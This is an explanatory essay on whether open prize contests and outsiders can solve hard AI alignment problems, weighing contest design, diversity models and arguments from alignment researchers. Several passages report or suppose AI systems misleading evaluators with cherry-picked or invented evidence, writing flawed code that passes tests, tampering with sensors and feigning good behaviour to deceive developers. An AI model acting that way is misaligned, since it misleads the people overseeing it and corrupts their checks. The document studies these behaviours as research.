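# Whether outsiders and open prize contests can solve hard alignment problems

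## What open contests are, and what makes an alignment problem hard

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, including when those people cannot check the systems' work. An open contest invites anyone to attempt a problem and offers a reward for the result. Contests on alignment problems have run since 2017, and supporters hope that a mathematician or a self-taught programmer from outside the field will see something its specialists have missed. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on the contest's design and partly on the problem, and alignment problems have a feature that most prize problems lack.

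### Answers that convince

*The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's page for a large alignment grant programme, describes the aim of alignment as AI systems that reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. This aim is easy to state, but it is hard to find out whether a system has met it.

Developers train language models partly by having evaluators rate or compare answers, then making the kinds of answer the evaluators prefer more common. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on the evaluators' ability to tell a good answer from a merely convincing one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested that ability. The researchers gave a model a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. Evaluators, most of them teachers, writers,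 editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained on a reward that imitated human approval, evaluators agreed with it 6 percentage points more often, but its accuracy hardly improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. The trained model cited cherry-picked or invented evidence. In a parallel experiment on programming, it produced partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote.

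The models were small, and the researchers knew the right answers because other people had worked them out with no time limit. A slower check would probably have caught most of these mistakes. Alignment problems become hard when no slower check is available because the system is more capable than its overseers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

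Using another AI as the judge does not remove the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward and suppressing its written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. By the end, the judge passed 94% of the answers, though only 20% were correct. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake. If *s* is the judge's own accuracy on those problems, it can accept at most 1 − *s* of the wrong answers. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of them, so the limit was 7%. For a judge that could solve none of them, the limit would be 100%, and the rule would give no protection. A human overseeing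 a far more capable system is in roughly this position.

Mathematics also has right answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests a different remedy, in which AI models argue in front of a judge. It warns that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

The judges of an alignment contest face a similar task. A proposal for overseeing a system that nobody can check is itself hard to check, and its author wants it to look right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research written by AI has this problem, because training on human feedback rewards research for appearing correct and reviewers with a lot to read catch fewer errors. The second reason would apply equally to a panel judging several hundred human entries.

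### Prizes, bounties, problem lists and grants

Most open contests are a form of broadcast search, which means publishing a problem to a large, unscreened audience and letting people choose whether to attempt it. Forms of broadcast search differ mainly in who loses out when the work fails, and in who judges the work and when. Research grants belong in the comparison because they are the usual alternative.

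| Form | What the funder announces | Who bears the risk of failure | Who judges, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge prize | A goal, and a reward for whoever first or best meets it | Entrants | The funder's judges, after the work, against the stated goal |
| Retroactive prize | No goal beforehand | Researchers, who work with no promise of payment | The funder's judges, after the work, by its value |
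| Bounty | One specific question and a small reward | Whoever tries, though each person stakes little | Usually the person who asked, when an answer arrives |
| Open problem list | A set of unsolved questions, usually with no reward | Researchers and their employers | The field at large, by reviewing and using the work |
| Research grant | A topic and a call for proposals | The funder | Reviewers, before the work, from the proposal and the applicant's record |

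The third column shows why challenge prizes appeal to funders. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that has run more than 100 prizes, points out that the funder pays only for success and doesn't have to estimate the cost of the research or choose a method. The entrants pay for the research themselves, and teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for a private reusable spacecraft spent more than $100 million between them.

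*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) divides prizes into absolute ones, which pay for reaching a technical target, and relative ones, which pay whoever outperforms the other entrants. The difference matters for alignment because an absolute prize needs a target that can be written down in advance. A relative prize can do without one, but it needs judges who can rank the entries.

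Retroactive prizes reward finished work, so they don't need a target set in advance. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, traces the argument for them to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who wrote in 2021 that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than to predict what will be. Invest in Results lists the Nobel Peace Prize among similar "recognition prizes", which reward work that winners completed before the competition. The drawback is that researchers need another source of income until they are paid. Gitcoin lists the timing of payments and the quality of evaluation among the problems it has not solved.

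In AI safety, "bounty" can mean a prize for answering a research question or a reward for finding faults in an AI company's systems. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used "safety bounties" in the second sense in a 2023 report. The judge of a research bounty has to decide whether an answer is right, which is often harder than confirming a fault that someone has demonstrated.

Grants can be as open as prizes in who may apply. The first round of the Alignment Project was open to researchers from any discipline and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Unlike in a prize contest, reviewers turned down over nine-tenths of the applicants before anyone had done the work, and a funded team's salaries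 are paid even if its idea fails.

In practice the forms overlap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is an open problem list, sorted by discipline so that readers from other fields can find the questions closest to their own, and it also served as the guide for grant applicants. The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 to 2019 does not fit neatly into any row of the table. According to Sempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, its purpose was to encourage better work in the area, which is too general for an entry to clearly meet or miss.

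### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is someone whose training or main work lies outside the problem's field. Someone can be an outsider in three different ways. An economics professor who takes up an alignment problem is an outsider by discipline. An engineer who studies alignment in the evenings, without the support of a laboratory or university, is an outsider by institution, but may know the literature very well. A student who has never finished a piece of research is an outsider by experience, even in the right department.

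People who argue about contests often confuse different kinds of outsider. If a veteran chemist solves a problem in biology, that is some evidence that researchers can solve problems outside their own field, but it isn't evidence about beginners, because the chemist had decades of research experience.

The boundary between insiders and outsiders is also hard to locate in alignment, since the field is young and people from elsewhere started it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concerns machine learning researchers only later turned into a technical agenda. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that of roughly 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30, only about 40% had been involved for two years or more.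 The respondents were volunteers from an online forum, so the proportions are rough. Still, someone who entered a contest in early 2022 and stayed in the field would have been among the more experienced people in that sample. Newcomers also arrive through training programmes such as MATS, whose *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features a physics graduate who now works on ways to verify how people develop and use AI.

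Expertise in AI does not make someone an insider in alignment either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics, of whom 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, were less familiar with some of the harder machine learning concepts.

Insiders partly decide who counts as an outsider. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge research, and that the AI safety field often excludes work that aims to prevent harm from AI. Someone the field treats as an outsider may therefore already be working on closely related problems.

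### What counts as success

A contest's most ambitious goal is to solve the problem it set. It can also succeed to a lesser degree if an entry contributes an idea that other researchers go on to use, or if the contest brings someone into the field who stays. Judges have to recognise a solution, but evidence of a useful idea comes from other people's later work, sometimes years afterwards, and evidence of a recruit comes from records of who works where.

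A contest that makes no progress on its problem can still recruit people, because entrants have to learn about the problem to attempt it. They keep what they learned, and the organisers get a list of people who were willing to try, with some evidence of how well each of them thinks. Challenge Works reports that evaluations of prize programmes in general often find the greatest value in the networks and public attention the programmes create, even when nobody reaches the technical goal.

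In 2022, Rethink Priorities did a quick study of a hypothetical alignment prize of up to $1 billion. Its central guess was that such a prize, done reasonably well, would attract about 175,000 hours of work, adding roughly 5% to all the hours people had ever spent on AI safety. That comes to about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize, or $570 if a $100 million prize attracted the same entries. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and later doubted its main comparison, with the Millennium Prizes in mathematics, so the figures are useful mainly for showing what a funder would have to estimate.

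A recruit only counts, though, if they would not have joined the field anyway. One of the author's colleagues made this point in the same study, arguing that unless a large share of the entrants are new to alignment, the contest merely moves existing researchers from one question to another. Large salaries might also work better than a prize, since a salary secures roughly full-time work and a prize may get ten hours of someone's spare time.

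For these reasons, the number of entries and winners is weak evidence of a contest's success. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, rather than what a human would believe) drew 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners, by Sempere's count, but those figures don't show which levels of success it reached, if any.

### Where the three views part

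People disagree about whether outsiders, reached through an open contest, can solve hard alignment problems. Some think they can, and would open the hardest problems to everyone and offer prizes for answers. Others think that solving such problems requires long immersion in the field. A third group expects the answer to depend on the form of the problem, and would use contests only for problems that can be stated exactly and whose solutions are easy to check.

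Part of the disagreement is about whether being an outsider helps. Specialists may share assumptions that outsiders don't, and studies of broadcast search give this idea some support. But outsiders also don't know what specialists have already tried without success, and this may be hard to learn in a field with few textbooks.

An alignment problem can also be hard to state precisely. A statement on the UK AI Security Institute's site says that the general goals of alignment "may be simple to state", but that making them concrete still requires a large amount of research. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of this gap, since a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without being able to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like. If finding the right question is most of the work, a contest can begin only after most of the work is done. Advocates of open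 contests can reply that parts of the problem are ready for a contest now, and that an outsider may also improve the question.

Recognising a correct answer is a separate difficulty, because even a clearly stated problem may have no easy way to test answers. A problem is checkable if judging a proposed answer takes much less effort than finding it. When a problem isn't checkable, an entrant's success depends on a panel's opinion. Rethink Priorities thought that "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" was a poor standard to offer serious people from other fields, and suggested problems closer to engineering, where a solution plainly works or doesn't. People disagree about whether the hardest parts of alignment contain many problems like that.

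The views also differ on what a contest is for. Someone who wants a solution will weigh the chance of getting one against the prize money and the judges' time, while someone who mainly wants more people in the field can accept a contest that nobody wins, as long as a training programme would not have found the same people for less.

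## The case for opening alignment problems to everyone

The sponsor of an open contest needs only one good answer and can discard the rest, so supporters don't have to show that the average outsider is as good at alignment research as the average specialist. Their case depends on how likely the entries are to include a good answer, and on how much better the specialists' own chances are.

### A hard problem may be easy in another form

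The difficulty of a problem depends partly on how the solver represents it. Suppose a sheet of paper has a cluster of points with a ring of other points around it, and the task is to separate the two groups with one straight line. This is impossible when the points are plotted by horizontal and vertical position (Cartesian coordinates), because no straight line separates a ring from what it encloses. Plotting each point's distance *r* from the centre against its direction *θ* (polar coordinates) turns the groups into two bands that a straight line can separate. Neither system is better in general. A straight line has the simple equation *y* = *mx* + *b* in Cartesian coordinates, but in polar coordinates its equation is *r* = *b* / (sin *θ* − *m* cos *θ*).

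A field may find a problem hard only because everyone in it learned to describe it the same way. They also can't tell which other description would help, or who has it, which is why it makes sense to ask everyone instead of inviting a few promising outsiders. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) gives the example of Florence's cathedral. In 1418 the office in charge of building it invited anyone to propose a way to construct the dome, a problem that had gone unsolved for 50 years. The office received more than a dozen designs, deliberated for over a year, and chose the one from Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

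Hong and Page (2004) modeled this idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Each solver in the model has a "perspective", a way of encoding possible solutions, and a "heuristic", a rule for choosing what to try next. A solver stops at a solution the heuristic can't improve. If solvers pass their best solution around, the group stops only at a solution that no member can improve.

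In Hong and Page's main simulation, the solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver had three step lengths, tried them in turn, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by their average scores, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. With steps of up to 20 points, the random team averaged 96.1 and the best team 93.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. All the solvers had the same perspective and differed only in their heuristics, although Hong and Page mention similar results from another experiment in which perspectives varied.

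They also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the model. It has a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is best, and a pool of solvers who agree on what each solution is worth. Hong and Page then assume that:

- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and a second run by the same solver changes nothing;
- every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point;
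- for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool moves on from it;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

If solvers are drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed, then with probability one there are numbers *N*₁ and *N*, with *N* larger, such that a random group of *N*₁ solvers outperforms the best *N*₁ from a random group of *N*. This is because a large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so it always reaches the best solution. If *N* is much larger still, the best *N*₁ are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck wherever that solver does.

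The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because a solver can move between two solutions of equal value without improving anything. In her example with four solutions, the whole pool did no better than its best member. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the proof, but Thompson considered the repaired theorem trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails, so the pool must do better. She illustrated this with a pool of six solvers, where the theorem would compare fifty random draws with the best fifty of 10,000 draws. Those best fifty would all be the same solver, and no employer chooses staff this way.

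Thompson attributed the random team's success in the simulation to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she assembled teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they scored below the median of 200 random teams.

Grim, Singer and colleagues answered this part of her criticism in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Hong and Page's measure counts solvers with step lengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though they take the same steps in another order. When Grim and colleagues instead built teams to cover as many different step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. Grim and colleagues also confirmed the original result, with the random team winning on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes.

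However, Grim and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. In the original simulation, the values of neighbouring points are unrelated, so a solver who does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next. The top scorers are lucky, not experts. When they smoothed the landscapes so that nearby solutions had similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another, and the team of top scorers moved slightly ahead. The random team regained its lead when the solvers had a wider range of steps to draw on.

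Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sides with Thompson. Hong and Page introduced their work by asking whether to hire the 20 top scorers on a test or 20 random applicants, but Romaniega objects that their theorem only compares a group that always succeeds with one imperfect individual. He also proves that ability beats diversity under different assumptions, which he considers at least as plausible. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from a replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

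The theorem is therefore poor evidence for open contests. But a weaker claim survives all these criticisms. A group gets stuck only where all its members get stuck, so a newcomer who gets stuck in different places may help the others make progress. The finding about smooth landscapes also gives advocates some support, because choosing the top performers works when past success predicts future success, and nobody has yet solved enough hard alignment problems to have that kind of record.

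Even the weaker claim depends on conditions that matter for alignment. Every solver in the model can tell a better solution from a worse one, which people often can't do with alignment proposals. The solvers are also all competent (in one run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3), so the model applies more naturally to experienced researchers from other disciplines than to beginners. They also build on each other's work, whereas entrants to most contests work separately. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gains in problem solving to combining people's tools, and explicitly not to having separate attempts. This favours a public list of problems, or a contest in several rounds with published entries, over a single round of sealed entries.

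### Many independent tries

Separate attempts have an argument of their own. If each of *n* entrants has a probability *p* of solving the problem, and their chances are independent, the probability of at least one solution is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 200 entrants independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A funder who rejects them all because each is unlikely to succeed could therefore be making a mistake.

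The argument's weak point is its assumption that entrants succeed or fail independently. If the 200 entrants have only ten distinct approaches between them, and everyone who takes the same approach succeeds or fails together, the contest amounts to ten tries and the probability falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Another hundred entrants with the same ten approaches would add nothing, while a single entrant with an eleventh would add almost a percentage point. The argument therefore depends on attracting outsiders, not just more people. A study of InnoCentive, a platform where companies post research problems, found that solvers further from a problem's field were more likely to succeed. But a broad call for entries doesn't guarantee variety, and many entries to the contest on eliciting latent knowledge converged on similar ideas. Publishing entries as they arrive would help people combine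 their tools, but it could also reduce variety by leading them to copy each other.

Entrants' chances can also be linked because nobody knows whether any of them can solve the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each entrant has a 2% probability of success and a 50% chance that none can succeed. The average is still 1%, but the probability that 200 entrants produce a solution is now about 49%, and adding more entrants cannot raise it above 50%.

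The formula gives the probability that at least one entry is a solution, but the judges still have to find it. With 200 entries and *p* = 1%, they should expect about two good entries and 198 bad ones. If they wrongly accept one bad entry in twenty, they will accept about ten bad entries along with the two good ones.

Each additional entrant also lowers everyone else's chance of winning and so their reason to work hard. In some economic models of contests, the best number of competitors is only two. Boudreau and colleagues measured both effects in competitions that TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, held between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder divided its entrants, typically several hundred at a time, into virtual rooms of at most 20. Each room got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, software scored the programs, and people competed mainly against others in their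 own room. Some people who signed up never appeared, so the number of rivals varied from room to room largely by chance. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 competitions, each consisting of one room working on one problem. The researchers adjusted for differences in skill.

The researchers measured how uncertain the right approach to a problem was by using TopCoder's own labels, which assigned each problem to one or more of 16 areas, such as geometry or graph theory. Problems in a single area usually had a standard method, and 82% of the 264 submissions to one such problem were correct. Problems that crossed areas often had no standard method. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened one of these, about basketball strategy, solved it.

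| Problems | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in top score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 points | −0.9 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| One area | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Several areas | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

Going from 15 entrants to 20 lowered the average score, which was about 283 points, by roughly 8%. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the fall to reduced effort, which they couldn't observe directly. Across all problems, the top score barely changed, because more tries made up for less effort per try. On problems that crossed areas, the top score rose by about 11 points, or 2.2 points per added entrant. The researchers showed that added entrants affected the top score differently on these problems than on single-area ones, but they did not test separately whether the 2.2-point gain differs from zero.

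The study concludes that organisers should open entry to all only when the right approach is highly uncertain. Alignment meets that condition. But 99% of the competitions had between 15 and 20 entrants, so the results don't show what happens with 200. The entrants were also elite programmers working on problems in their own field, and software judged their answers. The study supports the argument from many tries, but it isn't evidence about outsiders or about contests that need human judges.

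### Little expertise to give up

An able newcomer has less to catch up on in alignment than in physics or medicine, because the field has had much less time to accumulate expertise. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety since 2000, or about a year's work for 1,560 people. By a similarly rough estimate, people had spent 7 million hours on the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics over about two decades. The alignment field has grown since then, but most of the alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' 2024 survey had been involved for less than two years.

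Alignment also has no settled method, so a specialist may have spent years practicing an approach that fails, and it is hard to say whether a machine learning engineer, a logician or an economist has the most relevant training. In a mature field, by contrast, specialists know which techniques work, and someone who ignores those techniques will usually waste their time.

This argument is a stronger reason to let anyone answer than to offer a prize, because the same lack of agreement extends to the questions. Rethink Priorities found no consensus among alignment researchers on which questions matter most, and wondered whether the field was too young to identify the right one. The shortage of specialists also limits the contest, since they would have to write the questions and would probably judge the answers. The fewer specialists there are, the more research time each would lose to every round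 of entries.

### The proposal for a very large prize

The most ambitious version of the case is for a contest with prizes of tens of millions of dollars or more, which Rethink Priorities examined in the same 2022 study. Its author hoped the contest would attract outstanding people, such as winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The study takes it as common wisdom that the top 1–5% of researchers produce most of the valuable insights, so a few such recruits could matter more than hundreds of ordinary entrants. Some of these recruits might stay in the field, and the contest might also give alignment more prestige and encourage unusual collaborations, for instance between a mathematician, a psychologist and an evolutionary biologist. In the optimistic scenario, which the author gave a 5% chance, the contest would draw about 1.75 million hours of work and increase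 the total ever spent on AI safety by roughly half.

The FTX Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had already suggested some problems for prizes. One was to completely reverse-engineer a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system from 2014. Another was to make image recognition almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Both are closer to engineering than to theory, as were many successful past prize problems, including measuring longitude at sea.

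The author's colleagues and advisers raised several objections. Marie Buhl doubted that money would attract the right people, since established computer scientists already earn well and would give up a lot by changing direction, and those who care most about money may not be the best researchers. The TopCoder study gives this doubt some support, because the company's executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes. But TopCoder's entrants could use a high ranking to get a job, and a new alignment prize would have to earn that kind of standing. Oliver Zhang pointed out that the Millennium Prizes owe much of their appeal to their prestige among mathematicians. Zhang also suggested that a $100 million prize might attract nearly as many entries as a $1 billion one, and another adviser preferred several $10 million contests, each aimed at a different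 discipline.

The study also lists ways the contest could do harm. Talented people might become interested in advanced AI and end up making it more powerful instead of safer. Organisers could give alarming ideas less publicity by describing the problems without mentioning alignment, but another colleague warned that this might simply create excitement about powerful AI. A vague or trivial question could send many people in a useless direction and confirm some AI researchers' low opinion of alignment work. These risks are greater for a large prize, because the publicity that attracts entrants also makes a failure more visible.

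The author was "mildly excited" about the idea, and only if the organisers did it especially well. The main obstacle was finding a question worth the money. It would have to bear on the hardest parts of alignment, but researchers would need to be able to work on it without first adopting an unusual worldview. The author recommends waiting until nearly all alignment researchers accept the question, the intended entrants respond well to it, and a committed sceptic has tried to find fault with it.

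Its cheapest scenario is a pilot with a $1 million prize and about $10 million in running costs. If the entries showed that outsiders could make no progress, the funder would stop there. The pilot would at least test the assumption, which the author admits might be false, that alignment contains tractable questions outsiders can help answer.

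## The case that hard alignment problems need long immersion

Some people who have worked on alignment for a decade or more think a contest for eminent outsiders would fail, however large the prize. They accept that outsiders can be brilliant, but argue that the hardest part of alignment research is seeing where the difficulties lie, which takes either years of work on the problem or a rare ability that success in other fields doesn't reveal.

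### Talent proved where feedback is quick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on why people will probably fail to align AI systems much more capable than themselves. *What alignment-relevant abilities might Terence Tao lack?*, an online discussion named after a mathematician, quotes his passage about "geniuses" from fields with tight feedback loops, where people soon find out whether a result is good.

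Yudkowsky doubts that such people would do equally well without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, which may not be the fields that most needed it. The ability alignment requires is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it. They wouldn't know where the real difficulties are and couldn't tell good work from bad, so paying them $5 million each would not produce great alignment work.

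Yudkowsky describes this ability as noticing fatal flaws in a plan before anyone else points them out, and admits he doesn't know how to teach it. The claim is hard to test because the only evidence that someone has the ability is that they have already used it.

The essay does leave some room for outsiders. Yudkowsky gives better odds to very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. He would also have a little more hope if funders credibly promised to pay well for good work after it is done, and kept that promise separate from advance payments to people who look likely to produce it. The promise would amount to a retroactive prize open to anyone, though somebody would still have to recognise the good work.

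MIRI later published a revised version of the essay without the passage about geniuses. It keeps Yudkowsky's remark that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he doesn't object to physicists as such, and someone who moves into alignment early and stays is a different case from a professor who spends a few months on a prize problem.

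### Why newcomers end up on easier problems

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes what happens to newcomers who try to solve the hard problems. Wentworth, a theorist, thinks most of the field is "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

In Wentworth's example, two new researchers spend a few months on alignment. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy work. Bob works on having AIs debate each other and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Even if everyone is careful and honest, repeating this across a field leaves most people working on whatever yields results, whether or not it matters. A contest that pays for the best entry could make this worse, since Bob would have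 something to submit and Alice wouldn't.

Wentworth also thinks that people flinch away from the hardest part of a problem. A third researcher, Carol, realises that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check its work, which would corrupt the feedback used to train it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She may then say that the easier version is still useful progress, or that future AIs will handle the rest.

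However, Wentworth believes that training in physics does transfer to alignment. He says physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment "tend to immediately see footholds", and that the work requires roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He doesn't think doctorates in most other technical fields, including machine learning, give people the same general technical skill. After trying to train people himself, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He blames the field's recruitment through student clubs for bringing in people without that background, and would like physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

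Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) suggests why physics might help with his research, which looks for ways of summarising a physical system that any mind would find useful. In a box of gas, collisions between molecules rapidly magnify any uncertainty about their motion. Soon, the best anyone can do is predict the gas from its total energy, volume and number of molecules. A physicist already knows much of the mathematics involved. Wentworth hopes that a theory of such summaries would help researchers find the concepts inside an AI and direct the AI towards a good goal.

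Wentworth's evidence that physicists do better is mostly personal experience, including with people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference. One reviewer of his essay thought it mainly expressed a preference for physics-like approaches, and disputed its claims about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. The reviewer also argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of problems that people can make progress on.

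### The argument as four premises

Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about who can help, but their case against quick contributions from outsiders rests on similar premises:

1. The hard part is finding the right question.
2. Errors give no early signal.
3. Newcomers repeat mistakes that specialists already know about.
4. Judges cannot cheaply tell good work from bad.

If all four premises are true, most entries to an open contest will miss the problem, the entrants won't realise this on their own, and the organisers will struggle to find the exceptions. Some of the premises are better supported than others, and some apply to only part of alignment research.

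### Finding the question

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), by tsvibt, contains the strongest recent version of the claim about questions. After about a decade of work on these problems, tsvibt tells newcomers that they can't learn what the problems are by reading, because "There's no list." Researchers have hardly begun on basic questions such as what values are. The important problems are also hard to explain, so people who work on them get less funding, mentorship and collaboration.

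This would make a contest very hard to design. But tsvibt also warns newcomers against deferring to existing researchers about which questions to ask, and suggests reading little beyond Yudkowsky's work. If specialists haven't found the right questions either, an outsider has less to catch up on. Instead, tsvibt recommends practice, above all repeatedly inventing complete alignment proposals and working out why each would fail. An outsider can do that, but it takes much longer than writing one contest entry.

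Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), disputes the idea that only a rare kind of person can identify the difficulties. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he points out that ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly 20 technical ones in Yudkowsky's essay. About half of the ten overlap with Yudkowsky's, and Christiano thinks the others are, if anything, more important. ARC wrote the report for strangers to read, and an open contest used the same problem. So specialists can write down at least one hard question, although Carol's story suggests a newcomer may read it and still work on an easier one.

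Christiano accepts part of the premise. Researchers in many fields choose problems that seem just within reach, but people chose alignment because it was important, without making sure it could be solved.

### Learning from failure

People usually learn engineering through failure. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of early submarines, which often crashed, flooded or exploded before designers learned to build safe ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't learn alignment this way, because a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake.

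MIRI's version of Yudkowsky's essay acknowledges that developers can still experiment on weaker systems, but objects that some problems won't appear in them, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as late as the typical alignment problem of highly capable AI, about half of those problems will first appear after it.

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right the first time a failure would be catastrophic, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by deliberately creating deceptive behaviour in weaker models and studying it. He worries most about institutions, because companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

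Experiments since 2022 have given Christiano's side of this argument more support. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval made it more convincing but not much more accurate. A commenter on tsvibt's post mentions another experiment in which training a model on tasks full of loopholes made it misbehave more generally, unless the researchers presented exploiting the loopholes as acceptable. An outsider who predicted the opposite in either case could have learned from an experiment that they were wrong.

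In reply, tsvibt said that some of this work was good and useful for convincing people of the risks, but that it barely counted as alignment research. He compared the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon. In his analogy, most current experiments are like drawing better sketches of the Moon, while research into how AI models work internally is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Another commenter said that nobody at the AI company Anthropic had a theory that would justify great confidence that its methods will work on future models. Both sides accept that the experiments produce results, but they disagree about how far those results will generalise.

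The growth of experiments also affects who joins the field. Guzey argues in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* that machine learning researchers avoided alignment because it lacked practical problems and good benchmarks, which left them no way to show progress. On this account, many capable outsiders stayed away because of how the field presented its problems, so their absence is weak evidence about whether they could have solved them.

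### Old mistakes, and how long they take to unlearn

Wentworth estimates that about three-quarters of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. He says those with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour, as he did when he started. He considers these bad ideas, and thinks most newcomers need about five years to get from their first one to something plausibly useful. If he is right, many contest entries would repeat the same few ideas, so a contest would attract far fewer independent attempts than entries.

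These are tentative impressions, and specialists disagree about whether the most common "mistake" is a mistake. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise OpenAI's former alignment programme for planning to have AIs solve the problem, and write that Anthropic now seems to treat this idea as a central part of its strategy. A newcomer who proposes it may be unoriginal, but some of the field's largest employers have proposed it too.

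Wentworth also believes that a summer of training saved the median participant about three of the five years, mainly by having people find flaws in their own and each other's plans. If he is right, much of what immersion provides can be taught fairly quickly. Contest organisers could publish common proposals with the standard objections to each, or return first drafts with criticism.

The economist Benjamin Jones's "burden of knowledge" theory is a more general explanation of why reaching the frontier of a field takes time. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors now make their major contributions at an older age than a century ago. According to NBER's summary,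 *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, the average age rose by five or six years per century, even after Jones controlled for nationality and field. Only 7% of the achievements came from people aged 26 or younger.

*Against the burden of knowledge* argues against the theory but lists further evidence that fits it. Journal authors are getting older, teams are growing, and researchers contribute to several fields less often and are rewarded less when they do. The last point is related to the pivot penalty, in which a work has less impact the further its author moves from their earlier research.

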